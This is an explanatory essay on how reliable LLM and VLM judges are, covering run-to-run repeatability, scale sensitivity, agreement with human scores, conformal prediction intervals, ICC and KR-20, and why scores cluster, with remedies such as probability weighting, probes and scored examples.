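There are three ways to test a judge's score: ask the judge again, change the scale, or compare the score with a person's. A judge can pass any of these tests and fail the others, so calling it "reliable" means little without naming the test. For example, a judge that gives the picture of the grey cat a 4 out of 5 might give it a 3 when asked again, or a 60 out of 100, which is well below the equivalent of a 4. A person might give the same picture a 2 out of 5.

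### Asking again

If the software samples its answers, the judge's own probabilities limit its repeatability. In the earlier example, where the scores 2 to 5 had probabilities of 0.02, 0.13, 0.55 and 0.30, two runs give the same score with probability

0.02² + 0.13² + 0.55² + 0.30² ≈ 0.41.

This judge contradicts itself more often than not, though usually by only one point.

Real VLMs can be about this unsteady. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports a test in which three VLMs marked handwritten exam answers five times each. They repeated a mark exactly in only 36% to 50% of cases. Their intraclass correlations (ICCs) were still high, at 0.79 to 0.87, because most changes were small, typically about a quarter to a third of a mark. An ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences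 between items rather than between repeated scores for the same item.

Open-ended text is also hard to judge consistently. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the sampling variation, but it also hides the judge's uncertainty. Averaging several runs keeps more information. In the example, a single sampled score has a standard deviation of 0.70, while an average of ten has a standard deviation of 0.22. Neither method corrects a systematic error.

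Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that a judge can give the same score repeatedly and still agree poorly with people. Two text judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Their scores were identical across the three runs for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their correlations with people's average scores were only 0.28 and 0.34. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. The nine human raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them probably doesn't explain the low correlations. However, both judges are old and small, and a very weak model wrote the answers.

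Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence for images, although they used pairwise comparisons. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, they showed six VLMs pairs of images of the same scene, processed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most repeatable judge of overall quality, changing its choice between runs in 1.3% of cases, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 ranked the seven processing methods most like people did, with a correlation of 0.86. InternVL-3.5 was the least repeatable judge of colourfulness, yet its colourfulness ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. These correlations are imprecise because there were only seven methods to rank, but they give no reason to choose a judge for its repeatability alone.

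### Changing only the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested whether the numbers on the scale matter when everything else stays fixed. GPT-5 mini answered 2,284 questions and requests, including mathematics, programming and chat, and then judged its own answers on thirteen scales. The prompt always asked for one number that reflected correctness, completeness and quality. Only the minimum and maximum changed. Some scales were ordinary, such as 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, and others were deliberately odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48. Kim and colleagues converted every score to a common range:

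normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 normalised points from the score on the 0-to-5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The threshold of 10 is sensible because rounding to a whole number on a 0-to-5 scale can by itself move a score by up to 10 points.

The unusual scales account for part of this, but ordinary ones also had an effect. Between the 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 scales, 220 scores (9.6%) moved by more than 10 points. Between the 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 scales, 10.7% did.

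Kim and colleagues do not report a second run on the same scale, which is the main gap in the study. They set the temperature to 0, so random variation should be small, but some of these scores might still have changed in a second run.

The effect was larger when the judge had to assess quality instead of checking a known answer. With two more benchmarks included, an average of 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that required judgment, against 11.8% on tasks with a verifiable answer. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, was an exception at 9.9%. Its answers averaged 97.4, so the judge may have found nearly all of them excellent. Judging whether a picture fits a conversation is closer to the tasks that required judgment, but all of these tasks involved only text.

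#### Why 6.2 to 7.2 went so wrong

A follow-up experiment that used the 0-to-100 scale as its baseline produced the most extreme result. When the scale ran from 6.2 to 7.2, an average of 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

The judge's opinion of the answers probably hadn't changed much. It gave 58.5% of them a 7.0, a round number only 0.2 below the maximum. Because the scale is only one point wide, that score converts to 80. On the 0-to-5 scale, the same judge had given 78.9% of the answers a 5, which converts to 100.

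| Scale | Most common score | Share of answers with it | Normalised value | Scores that moved by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |

A narrow scale isn't enough to cause the problem, because 6.0 to 7.0 is just as narrow as 6.2 to 7.2. An awkward maximum isn't enough either, as 1.3 to 2.04 shows. The trouble starts when the judge's favourite number lies noticeably below the top of the scale. (The 59.2% for 3.7 to 4.7 is a little fragile, because a 4.6 is exactly 10 points below the maximum, right on the threshold.)

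Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they listed every allowed score, from 6.2 to 7.2 in steps of 0.1. In the other, they told the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. The table shows the share of scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Task | Original prompt | List of allowed scores | Maximum and minimum explained |
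|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Explaining the ends of the scale nearly solved the problem for mathematics, where "fully correct" has a clear meaning, but helped much less with chat, where a perfect answer is harder to define. Neither prompt described the scores in between. Describing every score, as the prompts for many image judges do, might work better, but Kim and colleagues leave that question open.

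Judges also differ in how much a change of scale affects their scores. On two sets of science and mathematics questions, changing the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% of GPT-5.4's and 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The language of the prompt also made a difference. On Arena-Hard, the same change of scale moved 28.8% of GPT-5 mini's scores by that much with English instructions and 53.8% with Korean ones, although the answers were in English both times.

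#### Rankings and pass marks

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to score eight generators on mathematics and chat, comparing six scales. The generators ranked in the same order on every scale.

A pass mark is much more sensitive to the scoring scale. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 91.1 on Arena-Hard when the scale ran from 0 to 5, and 87.6 when it ran from 0 to 10. A company that required an average of 90 would accept this model only on the 0-to-5 scale.

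In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges score 150 text items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The ICC between the people's average and the judges' average was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. Li and colleagues therefore favour 0 to 5, but the evidence is fairly weak and doesn't establish which scale is best. Each of the six benchmarks supplied only 25 items, and on one of them, MT-Bench, the 0-to-10 scale did best. When Li and colleagues varied the temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ICC with people on the 0-to-100 scale ranged from 0.70 to 0.78, a larger difference than the one between the best and worst scales.

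Their comparison of each judge with itself is more informative. Across the three scales, the judges' average ICC was 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for open-ended MT-Bench answers. Some of that disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, because the temperature was 1. Still, the difference between the two tasks supports the finding that scores are least stable on tasks without a clear answer.

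Image benchmarks also use different scales. MTEdit's judge scores from 0 to 10, while IMUG-Bench's scores from 0 to 5. Doubling an IMUG-Bench score doesn't make it comparable with an MTEdit score, even if the same judge gives both. A researcher could measure the scale's effect on image scores by having a judge score 100 images twice on each scale. The repeat runs would show how much the scores vary when the scale stays the same.

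### How far the score is from a person's

A judge whose scores are consistent on every scale might still disagree with people. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, using 5,717 items from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. Each item has an image, a question about it, a model's written answer and one person's score for the answer from 1 to 5, so the judges graded text about images, not generated images.

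| | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score as the person | 32.2% | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Within one point | 75.1% | 76.1% | 70.3% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Average width of 90% interval | 3.05 | 3.13 | 2.85 |

The results in the first two rows are very poor. People gave 31% of the answers a 4 and 76% a 3, 4 or 5, so a judge that always answered "4" would have done about as well. The correlations show that the judges did detect some differences in quality, which a judge that always gave the same score could not do.

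#### How conformal prediction works

A researcher who has only the judge's 4 would like to know what a person might have given. Conformal prediction turns the score into an interval that should contain the person's score with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had already applied the method to judges of text. It needs no retraining of the judge and no assumption about the shape of the judge's errors. The simplest version has four steps:

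1. Collect a calibration set of items that both the judge and a person have scored.
2. For each item, find the size of the difference between the two scores.
3. Sort these differences from smallest to largest. With n items and a target of 90%, take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new item, subtract this difference from the judge's score to get the bottom of the interval, and add it to get the top.

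Suppose the calibration set has 19 pictures. The judge matches the person on six, is one point off on eight, two points off on four and three points off on one. The position is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, and the 18th smallest difference is 2. If the judge gives a new picture a 4, the interval runs from 2 to 6, or from 2 to 5 on a scale that stops at 5.

This works because the new picture's difference is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list, so the probability that it is among the 18 smallest is at least 18/20, or 90%. This assumes that the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration set, so an interval calibrated on café posters has no such guarantee for story illustrations.

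The simplest version uses the same error margin for every item. Kumar and colleagues' main method also uses the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5, which a small neural network turns into a probability distribution over the score a person would give. For each calibration item, the method records how unlikely the person's actual score was under this distribution. It then sets a cut-off that about 90% of the calibration items meet, and a new item's interval covers the scores that meet the same cut-off. The interval can therefore be narrower when the judge's probabilities are more informative. For LLaVA-Critic, the main method reduced the average width only from 3.23 to 3.05.

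#### What an interval three points wide means

The widest possible interval on a scale from 1 to 5 is four points. An interval three points wide might run from 2 to 5, which rules out only a 1, so a person could have thought the answer was anything from fairly bad to excellent.

The judge's intervals add little to what one would know without a judge. People gave 89% of these answers a 2 or higher, so an interval from 2 to 5 for every answer would have contained nearly 90% of the human scores. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the ends of their intervals to whole numbers, 68.8% of the intervals covered the whole scale. The adjusted intervals contained the person's score about 98% of the time, so they were wider than needed to meet the 90% target.

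The 90% is also an average over all answers, and coverage can be much lower for the bad ones. Before the adjustment, LLaVA-Critic's intervals contained the person's score for 99.7% of the answers that people gave a 3, but for only 53% of those they gave a 1. A developer who wants to find the worst pictures should therefore check coverage for bad pictures separately.

The widths also varied a lot between types of task. For LLaVA-Critic, they ranged from 2.08 for AesBench, which covers image aesthetics, to 3.50 for questions about infographics. DiffusionDB, the category built on AI-generated images, had the second-widest intervals, at 3.41, and a correlation with people's scores of only 0.09. That is a bad sign for judges of generated images, although it comes from one category of 299 items and the judge was still grading written answers.

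Calibrating separately for easy, medium and hard tasks helped somewhat, making the adjusted intervals 17% narrower for easy tasks and slightly wider for hard ones. Combining the probabilities of all three judges did not help. The resulting intervals were 3.14 points wide, wider than those from Gemini alone.

#### The ranking-scoring gap

Kumar and colleagues also compare how well a judge ranks answers with how precisely it scores them, using what they call the ranking-scoring gap:

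gap = |r| − (1 − w / (K − 1)),

where r is the Pearson correlation with people, w is the average width of the intervals and K is the number of scores on the scale. The part in brackets is the share of the scale that a typical interval rules out. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap is

0.459 − (1 − 2.85/4) = 0.459 − 0.2875 ≈ 0.17.

A positive gap means the judge is better at ranking answers than at giving them precise scores. LLaVA-Critic had a gap of 0.28 on questions about charts, where its correlation was 0.51 but its intervals were 3.08 points wide. On WIT, a set of images from Wikipedia, its correlation was 0.16 and its intervals were 2.38 points wide, so the gap was −0.24. Because the correlation was so low, the narrower intervals may only mean that people's scores for WIT varied little.

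The gap is hard to interpret by itself because it is 0 both for a perfect judge, with a correlation of 1 and intervals of zero width, and for a useless judge, with a correlation of 0 and intervals that cover the whole scale. Reporting the correlation and the width is more informative.

The title's claim that VLM judges "can rank" is also generous. Correlations of 0.30 to 0.46 are modest, and they compare answers to different questions about different images. They don't establish that a judge can tell which of two answers to the same question is better, which someone choosing between two pictures for the same conversation needs to know.

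#### Is the judge or the person at fault?

The human scores may have been unreliable, because only one person scored each answer. If that person was careless or unusually strict, the judge's score would look wrong even when most people would agree with it.

This can widen the intervals a lot. Suppose a judge always gives the score a large panel would settle on, while a single annotator gives that score 60% of the time, one point more 20% of the time and one point less 20% of the time. The 90% interval would then extend one point either side of the judge's score, even though the judge made no mistakes. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that noisy calibration labels typically make the method too cautious about the true labels. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) reports the same effect in an experiment that added noise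 only to the calibration labels.

Kumar and colleagues compared their main results with those on Polaris, a set of 8,726 images with captions. Each caption's score in Polaris is the average of several people's scores. LLaVA-Critic's intervals were 0.68 points wide on Polaris, about 4.5 times narrower than on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and the model's correlation with human scores was 0.91, compared with 0.40 on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

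Better labels probably explain some of this, but the task changed too. Judging a caption is simpler than checking an answer about a chart or a mathematical diagram. Polaris also seems to contain many very bad captions. The published agreement rates imply that people scored at least 47% of the captions 1, and LLaVA-Critic gave 99.6% of those the same score. It gave a 5 to only 28% of the captions that people had scored 5. Images from a good generator would probably include far fewer obvious failures, so their intervals could be much wider.

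A judge can be unreliable even when the labels are clean. On a sample of 924 Polaris captions, Phi-4's intervals were 3.60 points wide and its correlation with people was 0.13. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the task and the labels matter more than the judge. The three judges happened to have intervals of similar width on MLLM-as-a-Judge, but the choice of judge made a very large difference on Polaris.

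Noisy labels probably account for part of the three-point width, but this comparison can't show how much. Measuring that would require several people to rescore the original 5,717 answers, changing the labels while keeping the task the same.

### Coefficients that describe the items

Some reliability coefficients are attractive because they need no human scores at all. But their values depend on the items as well as the judge. In simplified form,

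ICC = B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between items and W is the variance between repeated scores for the same item. Suppose W is 0.25 for a judge of pictures. If the pictures come from good and bad generators and B is 1, the ICC is 0.8. If they all come from one good generator and B is only 0.25, the ICC is 0.5, although the judge is exactly as steady as before.

In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored research reports containing text and images five times each. On one set of criteria, the intraclass correlation (ICC) of its scores was 0.88 for reports by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.70 for reports by GPT-5.4, although the variation in its scores relative to their average was about 0.21 for both. The ICC was probably lower for GPT-5.4 because its reports differed less from one another in quality.

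KR-20, the checklist statistic that came out at 0.52 for both a judge and an error-free scorer, has the same weakness. In that example, from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten claims. The correct verdicts were known, because each answer contained a chosen subset of the claims. With K items on the list,

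KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²),

where pⱼ is the share of answers that pass item j and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores.

KR-20 does not take into account whether verdicts are right. If all the answers are about equally good, their totals differ mostly by chance, and KR-20 is close to 0 even for a perfect judge. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, the same as Haiku's, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A simulated judge with 10% errors got nearly the same KR-20 (0.451) as one with 20% errors (0.457) that judged a more varied set of answers.

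Haiku's value (0.5223) nearly matched the error-free one (0.5231) partly by luck. Independent errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which raised it again. Mistakes that cluster in this way can therefore make a judge look more reliable.

Haiku's actual errors are much more useful. It accepted 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Counting errors this way requires correct verdicts for at least a sample of items, but a developer can see from the counts that the judge is too generous and which five items to rewrite first.

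## Why scores cluster on a few values

Some judges use only a few values of the scale, which is called score clustering. If a judge scores 100 pictures from 1 to 5 and gives 80 of them a 4, a researcher can't use those scores to rank the 80. Clustering often occurs with leniency, which means scoring everything higher than other raters do, and with scale compression, which means scoring poor pictures too high and good ones too low.

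The three judges below are invented. Each number is a judge's average score for the pictures that people gave the same score, from 1 to 5.

| Judge | People gave 1 | People gave 2 | People gave 3 | People gave 4 | People gave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compressed | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Clustered | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The lenient judge adds a point wherever the scale allows, so it preserves most of the ranking. The compressed judge uses only half the range, but its average scores still rise steadily with quality. The clustered judge gives a 4 to everything from terrible to good. The three patterns can overlap, and the clustered judge is also lenient and compressed.

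A cluster can also be correct. If people give the same 80 pictures a 4, the pictures really are about equally good. For *MentalChat16K* (2025), a set of mental-health conversations, two judges gave most responses 7 to 9 out of 10, which the paper attributes to the responses' high quality. That may be right, but the judges' scores alone can't establish it. To check, a researcher could have people score a sample, or add some plainly bad items and see whether the judges give them low scores.

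### What ties hide

One hundred pictures form 4,950 pairs. If 80 have the same score, at least 3,160 of those pairs, or 64%, are ties.

When most scores are the same, the difference between two averages can also depend on very few pictures. Suppose generator A gets eighty 4s, twelve 5s and eight 3s, while generator B gets eighty 4s, eight 5s and twelve 3s. The averages are 4.04 and 3.96. If both generators illustrated the same 100 conversations, the whole difference could come from four conversations in which A got a 5 and B got a 3. A judge that missed a small detail in the pictures for those four conversations, such as a cat's grey paw, could have ranked the wrong generator first.

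A finer scale doesn't reliably spread the scores out. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared scales on RewardBench, a set of paired text answers in which one is known to be better. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately and the software took the most likely score, 17% of pairs tied on a scale from 1 to 9 and 20% on a scale from 1 to 99. For Llama-3.1-8B, ties fell from 35% to 24% on the finer scale.

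### Averaging the judge's probabilities

The best-known remedy comes from an early system for judging text with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that on some tasks one score dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges also usually gave whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the printed score with an average of all the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each:

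score = p(s₁) × s₁ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ.

Two images with the same printed score can then get different results.

| Image | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

For image A, the weighted average is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.25 = 4.20. The judge's printed score is 4 for both images, but the next most likely score was 5 for A and 3 for B. If the software sampled one score for each image instead, A would score higher 52% of the time, B would score higher 6.5% of the time, and they would tie the rest of the time.

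GPT-4 did not output its probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 scores per item. In the example, an average of 20 samples would have a standard error of about 0.12, small enough to separate A from B in nearly every case.

Weighting brought modest gains in 2023. On summaries of news articles, it raised the average Spearman correlation with human judgments from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-4. On Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, GPT-4 did slightly worse with weighting (0.42) than without it (0.45). Liu and colleagues think this is because a tied pair counted neither for nor against the judge. With such a measure, a judge can sometimes do better by giving two summaries the same score than by ranking one above the other.

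*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* later provided stronger evidence that printed scores can discard useful information. The weighted average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on a RewardBench pair, the weighted average picked the better answer about 72% of the time.

#### When there is little left to average

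Weighting each possible score by its probability helps only when the judge gives substantial probability to more than one score. Suppose a judge gives "4" a probability of 0.998 for both image A and image B, and puts the remaining 0.002 on "5" for A and on "3" for B. The weighted scores are 4.002 and 3.998. A still ranks first, but a trivial change to the prompt could easily reverse such a small difference.

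Scores can cluster when the judge writes out its reasons before scoring. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring RewardBench answers from 1 to 9, the average standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from 0.82 points to 0.31, probably because the explanation settles on one line of reasoning and the score follows from it. The advantage of the probability-weighted average over the most likely score also shrank, from 4.0 percentage points to 2.3.

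A model judging images may still need to reason before it gives a score, so a researcher could instead sample several complete replies, each with its own reasoning, and average their scores. This takes more compute, but the average also accounts for differences in reasoning between replies.

Training may also narrow the probabilities. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probabilities for the first token of its answer on fewer options. This suggests that probability weighting may help less with models that have had a lot of this training, though the experiment wasn't about judging.

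### Ties in twelve judges

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how unstable and clustered single scores are. Twelve language models scored two written answers to each of 5,000 prompts, with each model scoring every answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4 had preferred one answer in each pair.

Even the most consistent judges departed from their most frequent score in 20% to 30% of ratings, and the least consistent did so in more than half. Preferred answers nearly always got high scores, often above 8 out of 10, but rejected answers scored only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B gave rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8. A one-point change between runs could therefore be as large as the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one.

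Girrbach and colleagues report how often the preferred answer scored higher and how often it scored at least as high. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties. The table shows the results for two of the judges.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
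| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

On the longer scale, both judges produced far fewer ties. For Llama, most of the new decisions were right. For InternLM, about as many were wrong as right, so it had little idea which of the tied answers was better. Fewer ties are only an improvement if the judge can tell the items apart. (The published prompt for the longer scale describes ten levels but asks for a whole number from 1 to 5, which may have confused some judges.)

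#### Three ways to get a finer score

Girrbach and colleagues tested three remedies. The first is G-Eval's probability weighting. The second is to ask the judge whether the answer is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The third is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations at the point where it would write its score. The table shows how often each method preferred the right answer, averaged over ten benchmarks.

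| Judge | Printed score, 1–10 | Probability weighting | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 57% | 80% | not tested |

Breaking ties at random makes the printed scores look better here than they are. A judge that is right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 10% and tied on the other half would get about 65%, because random choices are right on half of the ties on average.

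Probability weighting helped three of these judges but made both Qwen3 models much worse. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the decline to poorly calibrated probabilities. The prompts also differed. Judges wrote feedback before printing a score but had to give the weighted score immediately. Because the effect varies between judges, it makes sense to test probability weighting on a particular judge before using it.

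Using weighted scores to break ties didn't make scores much more accurate overall. On benchmarks where people or GPT-4 had scored each answer separately, the average correlation with those scores was 0.63 for Selene's printed scores and 0.64 for its weighted ones. For Phi-4, it was 0.59 for both.

Probe scores can also cluster, which is the problem probes are meant to solve. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model was very accurate on a fixed test set. But when it scored groups of four answers to the same prompt during training, its scores were nearly constant within every group examined. Scores from a probe on a smaller model varied more, and training with them produced a better final model.

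### Severity and compression in essay marks

The judges in that study were lenient, but not all judges are. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays on the 0-to-1,000 scale of Brazil's national school exam. The study's main hypotheses and methods were fixed before data collection.

Llama 3.3 70B was the only judge that gave higher marks than the human markers, by 30 points on average. The other eleven gave lower marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the lowest, at 189 points below the human marks, which made the spread between judges 219 points. Correlation barely reflected these differences, since every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. Upgrading a judge could also change its marks, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

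The judges also seemed to compress the scale. On average, they marked the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. These errors are uneven partly because the judges were harsh overall, scoring essays an average of 88 points below the human markers. Without that harshness, the errors would be about 150 points too high for weak essays and 128 too low for strong ones.

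These figures exaggerate the compression because of regression to the mean. An essay can reach the top fifth partly because its human marker was generous, and then almost any second marker would score it lower. Harsh marking can likewise put an essay near the bottom, where a second marker would usually score it higher. Even a perfect judge would therefore appear to compress the scale.

Sunkavalli tested whether errors in human marking could explain the apparent compression, using four sets of English essays that two trained people had marked independently. The study sorted the essays by one person's marks and measured the judges' errors against the other's, so a generous mark from the first person could no longer make a judge appear to compress the scale. All eleven judges still compressed the scale on two sets. There was no clear compression on the third set, and the pattern reversed on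 the fourth, which contained long narrative essays. Compression therefore seems real but dependent on the task, though this part of the study was exploratory rather than pre-registered.

A simple way to correct a judge's severity is to have it score items that people have already scored, then subtract its average error from its scores. Doing this with 100 essays reduced the typical error, averaged over the judges, from 191 to 160 points. Also allowing the correction to stretch the scale reduced it to 154. Corrections of this kind cannot separate two essays that the judge gave the same score. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, a harsh judge, wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. Subtracting its average error cut this to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%.

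### What might cause clustering

Different judges can use the scale very differently on the same items, so similarity between the items can't fully explain the clustering. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares judges on the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The GPT-OSS models used much of the scale from 1 to 10, while Qwen3 models mostly gave scores near 10. In the 2024 MLLM-as-a-Judge study, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini, LLaVA and CogVLM mostly gave answers about images scores around 4 out of 5, while GPT-4V's scores were more evenly spread.

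Scores also cluster when VLMs judge generated images. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) had six small open models score 173,810 fantasy portraits from 0 to 100 for how well they matched a written description. Qwen2-VL's scores averaged 82.8, with a standard deviation of only 5.8. MiniCPM-V averaged 56.0 with a standard deviation of 22.3, and Phi-3.5-Vision averaged 61.9 with one of 35.2. A wide spread doesn't make a judge accurate, though. Phi's scores were mostly either 0 or between 75 and 90, and there were no human scores to show which model was most accurate.

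Scores don't have to cluster on a few values. In *JudgeSense* (2026), 13 of 25 text judges used all five points of a coherence scale, and the other 12 used four. None of them reduced the scale to two values, though a judge that uses every value can still give most items the same score.

#### Agreeable training

Shah and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may lead small models to give high scores as a safe choice. Chen and colleagues suggest a related cause, a shortage of negative judgments in the training data. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group tested them. Researchers could do so by training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of positive and negative judgments and comparing their scores for the same pictures.

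Nearly all the judges in the essay audit scored more harshly than people did, which is evidence against agreeableness as a general explanation for clustering. Agreeableness could still explain why some judges' scores cluster near the top of the scale.

#### Nothing to compare with

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges give generous scores because most answers look strong in isolation. If so, showing the judge examples of good and bad items should help.

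Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested this with images in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*. They used patients' drawings of a clock showing ten past eleven, a common test for cognitive impairment, that people had scored from 0 to 5. The test set had about 100 drawings at each score, so their quality varied, but GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22% of the drawings people had scored 5 and a 0 to only 35% of those people had scored 0.

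Some of this compression would happen with any imperfect judge, because errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards. GPT-5 scored drawings too close to the middle somewhat more often than a vision model trained specifically for the task (34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6%).

When the prompt included 30 scored drawings, five for each score, GPT-5 recognised 52% of the 5s and 41% of the 0s. The lack of examples therefore seems to be one cause of the clustering, mainly at the top of the scale.

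Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remaining compression is a scoring habit rather than a failure of perception, because GPT-5 did sometimes give a 5. Without examples, it gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 drawings that people had scored 4. But it gave a 5 to slightly fewer of the drawings that people had scored 5 (22), so it may have been unable to tell a 4 from a 5, and the examples could have helped by teaching it the difference.

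The study also tested whether medical language makes the model cautious. Removing this language made the scores worse, and GPT-5 then recognised only 5% of the cases that should have scored 5. Caution about medical topics is therefore unlikely to explain the clustering.

#### Habits learned from people

People often avoid the ends of a scale too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may learn this habit from training on human preferences, but they did not test the idea. It would explain compression better than it would explain clustering near the top, and it fits poorly with the essay set on which compression reversed. More than one of these explanations could be true, and different judges' scores may cluster for different reasons.

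### Comparisons, examples and checklists

Pairwise comparison can separate two pictures that would both get a 4, but it doesn't help every judge. On RewardBench, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a best accuracy of 90.5% for GPT-4o when it picked between two answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores (79.3% against 74.2%), perhaps because comparing two answers is harder for a small model.

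Comparing images can also lead VLMs to report differences that people don't see. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three VLMs compared 60 pairs of generated images for which showed stronger evidence of a particular value. Most people called the images about the same in 30 pairs, but most VLMs did so in only 5. The VLMs did fairly well when most people chose an image, with most VLMs choosing the same one in 22 of 30 cases. The human annotators agreed with one another only 54% of the time, so the number of pairs that people called about the same is uncertain.

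Scored examples are more useful when the researcher needs a score with a fixed meaning. *MADRAG* (2026) retrieves essays that people have already scored and shows them to the judge, which was the main reason its scores improved at the extremes. Having several models debate the score helped less without the examples. Each example for this task would need a conversation as well as a picture, so thirty examples could make the prompt very long. A few examples at the scores that matter most, such as a picture that only just passes, would keep it shorter.

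A checklist spreads scores out by adding up separate answers. Ten yes-or-no questions can produce eleven different totals, although images that pass every question will still tie. In *QuizRank* (2025), a VLM answered questions about images of the same concept, and both the VLM and people gave different images different scores. This suggests that well-chosen questions can separate images that are all on topic.

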